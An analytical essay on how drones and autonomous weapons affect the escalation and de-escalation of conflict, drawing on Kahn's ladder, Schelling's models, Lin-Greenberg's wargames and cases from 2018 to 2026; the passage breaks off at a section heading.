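# How robots and autonomous systems affect the escalation and de-escalation of conflict

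## Escalation ladders, crisis stability and degrees of autonomy

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one of the parties regards as significant. De-escalation is the reverse. Armed forces now use uncrewed aircraft, boats and ground vehicles, along with automated sensors and software that advises commanders, and these systems can contribute to either. A drone can make an attack easier to order, or harder for the other side to interpret. It can also mean that a government loses a machine instead of a pilot. Military analysts disagree about which effects are stronger. Most of the concepts they use date from the Cold War, when American strategists tried to work out how a crisis between two nuclear powers might get out of hand.

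On 10 February 2018, an Iranian drone flew from Syria into Israeli airspace, and Israeli forces shot it down. Israel's commanders then had to decide whether to do nothing more, protest, or attack whoever had launched it. According to The Forge, an Australian defence publication, Israel's leaders judged that losing one drone would not deter Iran from sending more, so Israel struck the airbase it had come from. Syrian missiles brought down an Israeli F-16 during the raid. Israel responded with strikes on Syrian air defences and on military positions near Damascus, and the exchange stopped only after Russia intervened.

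Strategists distinguish vertical escalation, a rise in intensity through new weapons or new kinds of target, from horizontal escalation, a spread to new territory or parties. The Israeli replies involved some of both, moving the fighting from Israeli airspace to Syrian soil and then from one airbase to targets near Damascus.

### Kahn's ladder

Escalation is usually pictured as a ladder. The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn set out the ladder in *On Escalation* (1965), with 44 rungs. The rungs are increasingly risky, provocative and violent options, arranged in seven groups (Georgetown Security Studies Review, 2022). Six thresholds separate the groups (The Harvard Crimson, 1965).

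On the lowest rung, the "ostensible crisis", neither side takes the other's demands seriously. Rung 4 is a "Confrontation of Wills", rung 9 is "Dramatic Military Confrontations", and rung 12 is "Large Conventional War". Nuclear weapons first go off at rung 15, "Barely Nuclear War", which Kahn thought the parties might accept as an accident or a limited episode. The top rung is "spasm war", in which a country fires everything it has. The historian Lawrence Freedman, whom the magazine Prospect interviewed about the ladder, counts almost thirty distinct ways of using nuclear weapons among its rungs.

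The thresholds on an escalation ladder matter more than the rungs. Kahn also compared escalation to riding an elevator in a department store with seven floors, each stocked with options of varying intensity. Moving around one floor means fighting harder on the existing terms, while changing floors means crossing a threshold. Daniel Post, a former US Strategic Command officer, told Prospect that more Russian air sorties in Ukraine would not really be escalation, but a Russian attack on NATO supply dumps outside Ukraine would be. Kahn considered the first use of a nuclear weapon the clearest threshold. In extracts collected by the Hudson Institute, he argued that no other line in a war is so easy to define and understand, and that two or three uses would wear it away.

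According to Großwald's *Poland's Operational Commander Issues a Pre-Authorised Shoot-Down Order for a Jet Drone* (2026), the commander told F-16 pilots on 17 September that they could destroy a fast-moving object if it crossed the Polish border. It hit the ground four kilometres short. The border was a usable threshold because everyone knew where it was. Two months later, Poland asked its allies to consider shooting down Russian missiles over Ukraine if they were heading for NATO territory. Safronov's *Poland Calls on NATO to Shoot Down Russian Missiles Over Ukraine* (2026) reported that the alliance was reluctant to take that step. Even allies who agree on where the border is can disagree about where their own threshold for using force lies.

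### What the ladder gets wrong

Kahn used the escalation ladder to list options, with many paths between a minor crisis and all-out war, "none of which are necessarily or inexorably to be followed". He did not expect crises to go up one rung at a time, though readers have often taken the ladder more literally. Freedman calls it "too neat" and, without Kahn's explanations, "dangerously misleading".

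Real conflicts skip rungs on Kahn's ladder. His first three are diplomatic gestures and solemn declarations, but the exchange of February 2018, once it had begun, consisted entirely of strikes. Kevin Tebbit, a former head of Britain's Ministry of Defence, pointed out to Prospect that Britain and France never had the forces to go through Kahn's nuclear phases. Arms Control Wonk (2009), a blog on nuclear policy, criticizes Cold War writing on escalation for relying heavily on rational choice, which might be scarce once somebody had used a nuclear weapon.

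The two sides may have different escalation ladders. Kahn knew this, and drew up a hypothetical Soviet ladder that differed from the American one. The historian Beatrice Heuser calls it "very questionable" to assume that an opponent will read a signal as the sender meant it.

There is some simulated evidence of how this plays out. CSIS's *The Coming Storm* reports three crisis games from March 2022, in which more than 60 people with at least ten years' experience in national security played NATO or Russia over Ukraine. Cruise missiles hit a NATO supply hub in Poland, and the NATO players had to respond. Before the strike they had rated the expected benefit of their chosen options at 4.8 out of 10 and the risk of escalation at 4.1. Afterwards the benefit stood at 4.9 and the risk at 5.8, and they went ahead anyway. Both sides said they wanted to keep the war inside Ukraine, and neither was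 willing to signal as much to the other. One Russian team said it would rather sabotage a Polish weapons depot, perhaps by starting a fire with a commercial drone, because that might not trigger NATO's mutual-defence clause. Whether Poland would have put the fire on the same low rung is anyone's guess. (The designers built some escalation into the game, since each round brought a worse incident, so it cannot show how often real governments would behave this way.)

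One way round the problem is to judge each action separately instead of looking up its place in a fixed order. *Understanding Escalation*, by Mazarr, Massicot and colleagues, does this with a framework for evaluating the escalatory risks of policy actions. Another is to replace the ladder, which people climb on purpose, with a metaphor that allows for accidental escalation. Thomas Schelling, an economist and Kahn's colleague at RAND, preferred a curved slope that steepens towards a chasm, where nobody knows quite how much the next step adds to the chance of slipping.

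Kahn observed that one side can start a quarrel alone, but de-escalation usually requires both sides to agree unless one surrenders totally.

### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

Since a conflict can grow without anyone having decided that it should, analysts sort escalation by what the actor meant to do.

Escalation is deliberate when an actor knows a step will cross a threshold and takes it anyway, or takes it for that reason. The Israeli strike on the drone's home airbase was deliberate. An opponent can try to deter such a step because someone is weighing its consequences.

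Inadvertent escalation occurs when one side acts deliberately but does not foresee the effect on its opponent. In 1995, late in NATO's air campaign against the Bosnian Serb army, planners used Tomahawk cruise missiles against an air-defence target because the uncrewed missiles suited the job. Serb leaders, who had not faced cruise missiles before in that war, saw their use as a major escalation. Deterrence does not help in such a case, because the planners lacked information about how the other side saw things and did not know there was a threshold to respect.

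Accidental escalation starts with an error or a malfunction. In July 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The Forge blames the ship's automated combat system, Aegis, for the misidentification, but the US Navy's own investigation found that the system's data were sound and that the crew had misread them. The US government called the shootdown an accident, while Ayatollah Khomeini called it a "barbaric massacre" and urged Iranians to go to the front. Iran still accepted a UN ceasefire in its war with Iraq about two weeks later, so the error deepened the hostility without widening the war.

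Stray machines create many opportunities for such accidents. *Turkish defense ministry describes tricky shoot-down of wayward drone* (Yaylali, 2025) reports that Turkish forces had already had to neutralise uncrewed boats and drifting mines from across the Black Sea.

The categories blur when people have to interpret a machine's error. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) argues that escalation could arise from the interplay of automated systems, human decisions, incomplete information and pressure to respond, without an AI deciding to start a fight. History gives some reason to discount this possibility. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) points out that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that few conflicts have broken out without policymakers' authorisation. But that record comes overwhelmingly from forces with people in them, and it concerns how wars start. A malfunction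 could still push a crisis, or a war already under way, up several rungs. Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, uses the Cold War theory to examine whether AI makes such outcomes more likely.

### Crisis stability and the fear of being second

Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side gains by striking first. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined how it might break down even when both sides would prefer peace. In the book version, *The Strategy of Conflict*, an armed householder goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave, but the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot. The householder, suspecting that the burglar thinks this, may fire first in self-defence, which gives the burglar a reason to fire even sooner.

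Schelling (1980) turned this into a simple game. Give peace the value 1 for each side, and a simultaneous attack the value 0. A successful surprise attack is worth *h* to the attacker and −*h* to the victim. As long as *h* is below 1, peace is the best result for everybody. Now suppose there is a probability *P* that the other side attacks when it should not, through irrationality or by mistake. Then, on average:

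- holding fire is worth (1 − *P*) − *Ph*
- attacking is worth (1 − *P*)*h*

Holding fire is better whenever *P* < 1 − *h*, where *P* is the chance that the other side will attack by mistake and *h* is the value of a surprise attack relative to peace. If a surprise attack is worth half as much as peace, holding fire is better as long as *P* is below 50%. If it is worth 90% as much, a *P* slightly above 10% is enough to make striking first look prudent.

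Schelling was looking for a spiral in which each side's fear feeds the other's, but this version of the game does not produce one. If both probabilities are below the limit, both sides see this and hold fire. If one is above it, both attack at once. The spiral appears only when fear changes how likely a side is to shoot. A nervous householder's finger tightens on the trigger, the burglar notices, and his does too. Governments' warning systems can work in the same way, and Schelling called such a system "the rational, mechanical counterpart of our nervousness". A government that fears an attack can set its system to require less evidence before responding, which makes a false alarm more likely and so gives the other government grounds to do the same.

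These results are deduced from assumed values, and the game assumes that both sides know *P*, which no government in a crisis does. It still helps show how machines could affect a crisis. Drones that could reach missiles or command posts without warning would raise *h*, by an amount that depends on how many weapons survive. An autonomous system that might fire in error raises *P*. Forces that are hard to surprise lower *h*. Schelling also concluded that a country can gain by visibly reducing its own capacity for surprise, or by paying to improve its enemy's alarms. He compared the two sides to distrustful partners who keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one partner cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

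### Who is aboard, and who decides

Under remote control, a person steers the vehicle and fires any weapon from a distance. With a human in the loop, software may search, track and propose a target, but a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person supervises and can step in. A fully autonomous machine, once activated, selects and carries out its actions without human supervision.

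Official definitions do not exactly match these four. The Pentagon's 2012 directive, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, defined an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone activates it. The directive's next version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), calls for designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not oblige a person to approve every shot. Just Security, a law and policy journal, noted in July 2026 that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and that only doctrine and policy make them semi-autonomous. An opponent watching such a weapon approach cannot see which policy applies to it or whether that policy has changed.

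An uncrewed system has nobody aboard, but it is autonomous only if it makes decisions itself. When a Russian fighter collided with an American MQ-9 Reaper over the Black Sea in 2023, the Reaper had no crew to lose, but people were flying it remotely. The Vincennes, by contrast, was a crewed ship with a highly automated combat system.

Whether a vehicle has a crew affects how serious its loss is, and therefore the willingness to take risks and the pressure to retaliate, while autonomy affects how fast decisions are made and whether anyone can explain them afterwards. Writers on escalation often confuse the two. The Forge, for instance, counts remotely controlled drones as "automated" and cites the incidents of 2018 and 2023, along with Iran's shootdown of a US drone in 2019, as evidence about automated and autonomous weapons in general. Those incidents show the effects of having no crew, but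 provide very little evidence about machines that choose their own targets. An autonomous drone combines both effects, and they may work in opposite directions. A government might forgive the loss of such a drone quite easily and still find its unexplained behaviour alarming.

Eight mechanisms connect these systems to the level of violence, and each could work either way.

| Mechanism | How it could raise the level of violence | How it could lower it |
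|---|---|---|
| Loss of machines instead of crews | Leaders order missions they would refuse with pilots aboard | A wrecked machine creates less pressure to retaliate than a dead crew |
| Signalling | An opponent reads a cheap machine as a sign of weak resolve and tests it | A government can warn or show its presence without endangering anyone |
| Machine speed | Automated systems trade blows before people can step in | Fast defences stop an attack before it causes losses that demand an answer |
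| Early warning | A false alarm sets off a real attack | Better detection gives leaders the confidence to wait |
| Strikes on weapons of mass destruction before use | A state that expects to lose its weapons uses them first | A successful strike removes the weapon before anyone can fire it |
| Work in contaminated areas | Forces that can operate after a chemical or nuclear attack keep fighting | Robots limit the harm, so the attacker gains less from the attack |
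| AI advice | A model recommends force and tired officials go along with it | A model points out a peaceful option, or a misreading, that its users had missed |
| Means of stopping | A machine that has lost its link goes on attacking after a ceasefire | Recall commands and recorded data help a government halt an error and explain it |

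## When a machine is lost instead of a crew

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed across its border. Moscow denied losing an aircraft and took no visible action. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian attack jet, whose pilot died. Russia then bombed Turkish-backed rebels and a Turkish supply convoy in Syria, sent a warship with long-range air defences to the Mediterranean, and announced sanctions. Both incidents involved the same countries and the same border, and the most obvious difference was that the second aircraft had a pilot on board.

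Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT who commands a US Air Force reserve squadron, thinks this difference holds generally. In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), he calls the idea "remote-controlled restraint" and derives it from two motives for retaliation. One motive is to prevent the next attack, by destroying the weapon that fired or punishing the attacker for using it. A government that has lost only a machine sees less to prevent, and has more reason to worry that a heavy response will provoke a heavier one. The other motive is anger, which makes people more willing to take risks to avenge a wrong, and losing a machine should cause less anger than losing a crew.

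A government can also keep quiet about a lost drone, because there is no body to bring home and no prisoner for the other side to display. In 1960, a Soviet missile brought down a U-2 spy plane flown by the American pilot Gary Powers, and his capture led to the cancellation of a summit between Eisenhower and Khrushchev. In MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, Lin-Greenberg suggests that if the plane had been a drone, both governments would probably have said nothing and the summit would have gone ahead.

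The argument covers how a government responds to losing its own aircraft, but it does not directly address how one responds to being bombed by a drone, which is an important limitation.

### Seven teams and one missile

In *Game of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2019) describes testing the idea at MIT Lincoln Labs and Harvard in autumn 2017. He randomly divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams. About half the players had worked in air defence or with drones. Each team played the same planning cell at a US air operations centre and had 30 minutes to write a response plan for a senior commander.

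All seven teams faced the same scenario, except for the type of aircraft lost. Dakastan, a fictional US ally, is in a territorial dispute with its neighbour Katunia. A Katunian surface-to-air missile shoots down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, and the wreckage falls in Katunia. For four teams, the aircraft was an MQ-1 Predator drone. For the other three, it was an MC-12 Liberty, a plane that does similar work, and its crew of four was killed.

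None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended a military strike. One moved its flights further from the border and asked diplomats to condemn the attack. Another wanted a condemnation at the United Nations, fighter escorts for later drones, and a threat of sanctions unless Katunia pulled its missiles back from the border. A third sent a formal protest, raised the alert level of US forces and flew another reconnaissance mission to show it would not be driven off. The fourth flew a show of force.

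All three teams that lost a crew recommended strikes. Two chose Katunian military facilities. One of these teams picked aircraft hangars, partly because few people were likely to be inside, and the other picked a single missile launcher. The third team planned to hit any Katunian forces that got in the way of recovering the bodies, which is less like retaliation. Two of the three were ready to send troops into Katunia to recover the remains. Only one of the teams that lost a drone considered a military operation to recover or destroy the wreckage, and only "if easy".

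Lin-Greenberg notes that seven games are too few for the usual statistical inference. But all three teams that lost a crew recommended strikes, and none of the four that lost only a machine did. If three of the seven teams were going to recommend strikes whatever they had lost, the chance that random assignment would put exactly those three in the group that lost a crew is 1 in 35. The result is therefore unlikely to be luck, though it comes from only 28 players and one scenario.

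The teams' discussions give some idea of why they chose as they did. Players who had lost a Predator joked about it, and one team agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator." An Army colonel whose team had lost a crew announced, "The gloves are off." All three teams that had lost a crew wanted to reduce Katunia's ability to attack again, while none of the teams that had lost a drone did. This difference supports the part of the argument about need.

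The part about anger has weaker support. Lin-Greenberg inferred it largely from the players' tone, and none of them used a word like "vengeance" or "reprisal" (he suggests that their training in the law of war may have discouraged such language). Most teams that lost a drone also worried about appearing weak, although he had expected this to concern them less. One of these teams initially agreed to destroy the missile site but settled for the show of force.

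### If the pilot survives

Every crew member in the wargame died, so the wargame cannot separate the effect of having people aboard from the effect of their deaths. Lin-Greenberg addressed this with a survey experiment on 158 US military officers. They read a similar story about the loss of either a drone or a crewed aircraft, whose pilot had died, been captured by the enemy, or been rescued by US forces. They then picked one of five replies: no action, a diplomatic protest, economic sanctions, a show of force, or a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, the officers chose milder replies to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

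*Remote Controlled Restraint* (Lin-Greenberg, 2019), a doctoral dissertation from an earlier round of the same research, has more detailed figures. It reports the answers of 78 officers and 1,609 members of the American public. In the scenario, a rival country shot down either a crewed U-2 or a Global Hawk drone in international airspace. The officers read that the rival was a strong regional power, while the public version varied its strength. The table gives the share who chose one of the two military replies, a show of force or an airstrike.

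| What the United States lost | Officers | Public, weak rival | Public, strong rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed aircraft, pilot killed | 81% | 46% | 48% |
| Crewed aircraft, pilot captured | 68% | 52% | 48% |
| Crewed aircraft, pilot rescued | 53% | 37% | 34% |
| Drone | 37% | 24% | 16% |

Among the officers, the difference between a rescued pilot and a drone is three people, ten out of 19 against seven out of 19, which could easily be chance. The public groups are about ten times as large and show the same pattern, so the effect is probably real. Lin-Greenberg suggests that firing at a crewed aircraft shows a willingness to kill, and that the pilot's survival was just luck.

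Israel's response to the loss of its F-16 in February 2018 may be an example. Alnajar, a reviewer at Kennesaw State University, notes that Israel reportedly destroyed more than half of Syria's air defences, although the pilot had survived.

Four of the 19 officers who lost a drone still wanted the airstrike. One lieutenant colonel wrote that the policy response should be the same whether or not the aircraft had a crew.

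### What the games leave out

All the players were American, and they were planning for a military that can replace a Predator fairly easily. Lin-Greenberg accepts that a state with a small drone fleet might lose patience sooner. The players were also military officers and staff, who advise on such decisions but seldom make them. An elected leader may care more about public opinion, although the public survey suggests that the public would often favor the same response.

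The games were also one-sided. Katunia was fictional and never responded, so the games showed how people choose a first reply but could not show whether the crisis would have grown afterward. A weak reply might have encouraged Katunia to shoot down another drone. One of the restrained teams had threatened armed retaliation for any further attack, so a second shootdown would have put the team's credibility at stake.

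The aircraft was also unarmed, and a Predator cost only a little over $4 million, compared with $17 million for the MC-12. One player described the Predator as "a mostly disposable asset". The games therefore provide little evidence about armed drones or drones that cost more than a fighter.

### Easier to send and easier to shoot at

If leaders lose little when they lose a drone, they will send drones on missions they would not send pilots on. Declassified records in the dissertation show that American officials often preferred drones for the riskiest reconnaissance flights over communist countries during the Cold War, though some worried that drones collected poorer intelligence or that a lost one would expose its technology. China now regularly flies drones near islands that Japan also claims.

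A country facing another's drone has a similar incentive to shoot. In a separate scenario, Lin-Greenberg's teams had to respond to an armed Katunian aircraft that was half an hour from an airbase and not answering its radio. For three teams it was a crewed Su-25 attack jet, and for four it was a CH-4 attack drone. The teams facing the jet looked for innocent explanations, such as a defecting pilot, a lost pilot, or a broken radio. They planned to intercept and escort it, and in two cases to fire warning shots, before considering anything more forceful.

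The teams facing the drone were quicker to assume hostile intent. Three of them sent fighters up first but tended to leave out the later steps, and the fourth prepared to shoot and called it a "turkey shoot". All three teams facing the jet talked about the danger of escalation, compared with one of the four facing the drone. The drone teams also had a practical reason to skip warning shots, which are of little use when there is no pilot to see them.

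The matching survey of officers gave a starker result. When officers were asked for the highest appropriate response to an armed intruding aircraft, 51.3% chose shooting it down if it was a drone and 10.3% if it was a crewed jet, even though both aircraft behaved identically.

Lin-Greenberg thinks officers may assume their opponents feel about drones as they do. None of the players put it that way, but several assumed the other side would tolerate losing a drone. An opponent who felt differently would see the shootdown as a serious attack, which would lead to inadvertent escalation.

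Lin-Greenberg (2025), in *The Remote Revolution*, argues that drones make confrontations more frequent but less likely to grow, and that they have added rungs to the escalation ladder. Besides restraint after a loss, he credits the intelligence drones collect, which can prevent a misjudgement, and the fact that a drone attack offends the target's honour less than an attack by a crewed aircraft. He calls the increase in frequency a moral hazard. In a Boston talk reported in Vercesi (2026), also titled *The Remote Revolution*, he described the resulting conflicts as more frequent but generally less intense.

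Lin-Greenberg writes that his predictions are only probabilistic and that drones do not prevent war. The publisher's description makes a stronger claim, that the findings "prove conclusively" that drones are less destabilising than people commonly argue.

Alnajar's main criticism is that the book never adds the two effects together. It bases policy advice about whole conflicts on evidence about single incidents, and many mild incidents may involve more violence in total than a few serious ones.

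The dissertation's figures suggest that intruding drones might lead to more airstrikes than intruding crewed jets, even though officers are more restrained after losing a drone than after losing a pilot. Among officers facing an intruder, 51% would accept shooting down a drone and 10% a crewed jet. Among officers who had lost an aircraft, 21% wanted an airstrike if it was a drone and 57% if it was crewed and the pilot had died. Multiplying these percentages gives a rough estimate of 11 airstrikes per hundred intruding drones and 6 per hundred intruding jets.

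This calculation is an illustration rather than a forecast, because the two surveys described different incidents and both questioned only Americans. A government whose armed drone was trespassing would also have less to complain about than one whose aircraft was in international airspace. On the other hand, the calculation assumes equal numbers of drones and jets, and the gap would widen if governments sent more drones than jets.

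### Iran and the Global Hawk, 2019

On 20 June 2019 an Iranian surface-to-air missile destroyed a US Navy Global Hawk surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. Both governments agreed on this but disagreed about exactly where the drone had been, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *How a 'Game of Drones' May Have Influenced U.S. Response* (2019). President Trump approved strikes on Iran, then called them off. He said he did so ten minutes beforehand, after hearing that about 150 people might die, which he considered disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone. The United States carried out a cyberattack instead.

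Trump gave the reason Lin-Greenberg's argument would predict. "We had nobody in the drone," he said, adding that it would have made a big difference if someone had been aboard. A Global Hawk cost roughly $123 million, more than any version of the F-35 fighter, so a low price cannot explain the restraint, though it might have if the drone had been a Predator.

The loss of the drone came within minutes of causing an airstrike. The World's *Ladder theory* (2022) concludes that the shootdown didn't start a wider war because the drone had no crew. No one can know that, because Trump was also weighing Iranian deaths, and a president who worried less about them might have gone ahead with the strike.

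According to MIT Political Science's *A new world of warcraft*, Iran wanted to signal its displeasure with American activity in the Gulf, and it shot down a drone rather than a crewed reconnaissance aircraft. It had reportedly tried to shoot down a Predator in 2012, and Lin-Greenberg said in Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more* (2019) that the American response then was "pretty muted". If Iran fired in 2019 because it expected restraint, the absence of a crew both encouraged the attack and made the American response milder.

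### India and Pakistan, May 2025

In February 2019, Pakistan shot down an Indian fighter and captured its pilot. India reportedly threatened missile strikes, and Pakistan released him before any took place. Six years later, the two countries fought for four days without, as far as is known, either side sending a crewed aircraft into the other's airspace. They also attacked each other with drones for the first time.

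The crisis began on 22 April 2025, when gunmen killed 26 tourists at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), by the political scientist Christopher Clary, uses official briefings, satellite images, videos and debris to reconstruct what followed. Both governments made claims that Clary could not confirm, and Pakistan made more of them. The order of events on the last night is still unclear.

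Shortly after midnight on 7 May, India struck nine sites in Pakistan-administered Kashmir and the Pakistani province of Punjab that it linked to terrorist groups. The weapons included cruise missiles, glide bombs, guided artillery and munitions delivered by drone. India avoided Pakistani military targets and described the strikes as non-escalatory. Pakistan reported 40 civilian deaths. Within hours, Pakistani forces shot down several Indian jets, perhaps as many as four, over Indian territory.

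India would not say at the time whether it had lost any jets, only that its pilots were safe. This fits poorly with the survey finding that people want a stronger response to the loss of a crewed aircraft than to that of a drone, even if the pilot survives. India did not publicly justify any of its later attacks by the loss of the jets, though Lin-Greenberg expects such silence to be easier when the lost aircraft is a drone. The losses may still have affected India's choice of targets, since it later attacked Pakistan's air defences.

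That night Pakistan apparently sent drones towards fifteen places in northern and western India. By 9 May India had reported several hundred attacks over two nights. Many of the drones were basic models, perhaps sent to clutter radar screens and make Indian air-defence crews reveal their positions. The drones did little damage, and Pakistan denied sending any.

On the morning of 8 May, India replied with Harpy and Harop drones, Israeli-made weapons that can home in on a radar and crash into it. India said it was answering in the "same domain, with the same intensity" and that it had put an air-defence radar in Lahore out of action. Pakistan acknowledged four wounded soldiers and some damaged equipment, and reported a civilian death.

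The two sides then disagreed about who was escalating. Since Pakistan had denied the first drone attack, its public saw the Indian reply as new aggression, and its military spokesman said that India had "lost the plot". Even Pakistanis who believed the Indian account could object that India had attacked targets in Karachi and Lahore, their two largest cities, while the Pakistani drones had gone to much smaller places. Lin-Greenberg thinks drones help calm conflicts because they are easy to disown, which lets a government ignore the loss of one. Here Pakistan disowned an attack, and its denial made India's response look unprovoked.

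The night of 8 May was similar, though Pakistan may have sent somewhat more drones. India sent armed drones against four air-defence sites and said that one had destroyed another radar. Pakistan claimed to have shot down 48 Indian drones between that evening and midday on 9 May. US Vice President Vance called the conflict "fundamentally none of our business" on 8 May, but the next day, after alarming intelligence that nobody has fully explained, he telephoned Prime Minister Modi to warn that a dramatic escalation was likely.

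That night, Pakistan used larger attack drones than before, along with Fatah-I and Fatah-II ballistic missiles. India struck at least eleven sites, most of them airbases and radars, using decoy and radar-hunting drones together with cruise missiles and other long-range weapons. One target was Nur Khan airbase, near the Pakistani capital and little more than a kilometre from the offices that handle Pakistan's nuclear planning. Satellite images show damage at most of the bases India named. No clear image shows serious damage from the Pakistani missiles, and India probably intercepted many of them.

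The fighting ended on 10 May after a series of phone calls. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio spoke to Pakistan's army chief, who seems to have agreed then or soon afterwards to seek a ceasefire. Pakistan announced a meeting of the body that controls its nuclear weapons, but a few hours later its defence minister said no meeting had been scheduled. According to an Indian timeline, Pakistan's director of military operations rang his Indian counterpart at 9:15 am and got no answer. The two men spoke at 1:15 pm and again at 3:30 pm, when they agreed to stop fighting. President Trump announced the ceasefire about two hours later, before either government did.

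### Did the drones hold the crisis back?

Drones probably did limit escalation between India and Pakistan for about two days. After 7 May they mostly took the place of missiles and aircraft, and they killed few people. The Stimson Center puts total deaths at under 200, with more than 50 from small arms, mortar and artillery fire near the line that divides Kashmir. As Lin-Greenberg would expect, neither government gave the loss of its own drones as a reason to escalate, according to the Center, although both lost many.

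But India had opened with cruise missiles, so the drones were not a milder first step that made heavier attacks unnecessary. They also helped prepare the final strikes, because each radar India destroyed on 8 and 9 May left Pakistan slightly less able to resist on the 10th. A Pakistani officer could fairly have seen these events as either a limited reply or the opening stage of a larger air campaign.

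The Indian air marshal in charge of air operations later said that "relentless attacks" by Pakistani drones had persuaded his leaders to strike "where it would hurt". By his account, the drones led to the missile strikes. It is hard to be sure, because Pakistan had promised to avenge the strikes of 7 May and might have fired its missiles anyway, and because the air marshal, speaking at a press conference, had an interest in presenting India's attack as a reply.

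For *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, McClafferty (2026) interviewed 30 Indian and Pakistani experts, former diplomats and retired officers, and concluded that the escalation was mainly deliberate. Both sides thought they could fight a limited conventional battle without provoking nuclear use, and this confidence made them bolder. India now says it has established a right to strike in response to terrorism, while Pakistan says it has denied India that right. Cheap drones suit governments that want to act on that kind of confidence, and the next crisis may start with more drones.

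### Drones over NATO territory

On the night of 9 September 2025, around twenty Russian drones entered Polish airspace, and Polish and Dutch fighters shot down several of them. Poland asked for consultations with its allies under Article 4 of the NATO treaty, and NATO reinforced its air defences in the east. Neither Poland nor its allies attacked Russia in response. Ten days later, three Russian MiG-31 fighters flew into Estonian airspace, and allied jets intercepted them without firing. Estonia also asked for consultations.

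MIT News presents these episodes as part of Lin-Greenberg's pattern, in which governments shoot at drones and escort jets away. They fit the pattern, since allied pilots shot down drones, as about half of the surveyed officers said would be appropriate, and Russia did not retaliate for the losses. But the drones and jets also differed in how they could respond to interception. A fighter pilot can see an interceptor and turn round, while a drone on a programmed course will keep going until it crashes or explodes, so shooting may be the only way to stop it.

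The two incidents also drew much the same diplomatic reaction. Judged by that reaction, Poland and Estonia considered them about equally serious, although their armed forces handled them differently.

Some of the drones that entered NATO countries in 2025 and 2026 were Ukrainian and had strayed off course. No allied government treated them as an attack by Ukraine. The argument about retaliation hardly applies to such cases, because there is no hostile act to avenge or enemy to deter. Stray drones are still a safety problem, and an air-defence crew may have to decide whether to fire before anyone knows whose drone it is.

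Poland has become more willing to shoot, and in September 2026 it gave F-16 pilots standing permission to do so. Its allies have been reluctant to fire over Ukraine, which suggests that the target's location matters as much as whether anyone is aboard.

So far the incursions over NATO territory have caused little harm, which makes them a mild test.

### Armed drones, large numbers and attacks on the homeland

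An attack by drone removes the risk to the attacker's pilots, but not to the people attacked. In January 2024 a drone sent by an Iran-backed militia killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan, and the United States responded with airstrikes on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Because Americans had died, it made no practical difference that the drone had no crew. Armed drones used in this way ought to produce roughly the same retaliation as missiles, and nothing in Lin-Greenberg's shootdown experiments suggests otherwise. He separately claims in his book that a drone attack offends the victim's honour less, but the response to the deaths in Jordan shows that this effect has limits.

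Large numbers of drones can change how both sides respond. Lin-Greenberg concedes that repeated losses could bring a stronger reply from the drones' owner, especially if they begin to affect its ability to operate. The Indian reaction on 10 May suggests that a country under attack sees a few drones as a nuisance or a probe, but several hundred as a campaign.

Good defences can delay that point. India stopped most of the Pakistani drones and for two days limited its reply to radars and air-defence sites. When Iran launched more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel in April 2024, Israel and its partners intercepted nearly all of them, and Israel's response was a small strike near Isfahan. In both cases leaders had few deaths to respond to. The interceptions probably did more to encourage restraint than the lack of pilots did, though two cases are too few to establish this, and the Iranian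 attack included many ballistic missiles.

The evidence is thinnest for strikes on the homeland. As Alnajar notes, the book's systematic case studies stop in May 2022. They leave out most of Israel's war with Hezbollah in autumn 2024 and Russia's bombardment of Ukrainian cities with Shahed drones, and the Iranian attack gets a single sentence. The Ukrainian case would not settle the question, because the two countries were already in a full-scale war and had few less intense forms of conflict to return to. A drone's target may also matter more than its price, as with the Russian nuclear-capable bombers that Ukraine attacked in Operation Spider's Web in June 2025. An American officer who would not go to war over a Predator was thinking of an unarmed aircraft that crashed in a foreign country.

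## Using machines to signal resolve and make threats credible

A government that cares little about losing a drone can more easily overlook the loss, but that indifference is a drawback when it wants to use a drone as a warning. An opponent who knows that American officers would not go to war over a Predator may not be much impressed when one appears.

Governments make threats to get their way without fighting. They use deterrence to stop an opponent from acting, and compellence to make it act or undo something it has done. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) note in *Delegating Destruction* that compellence is usually harder, partly because everyone can see when the target gives in.

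Suppose the target of a threat would gain *B* by defying it, and the threatened attack would cost the target *D*. The target puts the chance of an attack at *p* if it defies the threat and at *q* if it complies. On average, complying is better when

(*p* − *q*)*D* > *B*

For a threat to work, the extra risk from defiance, multiplied by the damage *D*, has to exceed what the target would gain by defying it. With nuclear weapons, *D* is so large that even a small extra risk may be enough. But a target that expects an attack whatever it does has no reason to give in, so a threat also needs a believable promise of restraint. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (Leys, 2018) takes this point from Schelling.

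A government can make a threat it has no intention of carrying out. To show that it is not bluffing, it can accept a loss now that a bluffer would refuse to accept, which political scientists call sinking costs. It can also tie its hands by giving up the freedom to back down later. Schelling's examples of tied hands include an army that burns the bridge behind it. Another comes from the game of chicken, in which two cars race towards each other and the first driver to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window will probably win.

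### Why lives at risk are convincing

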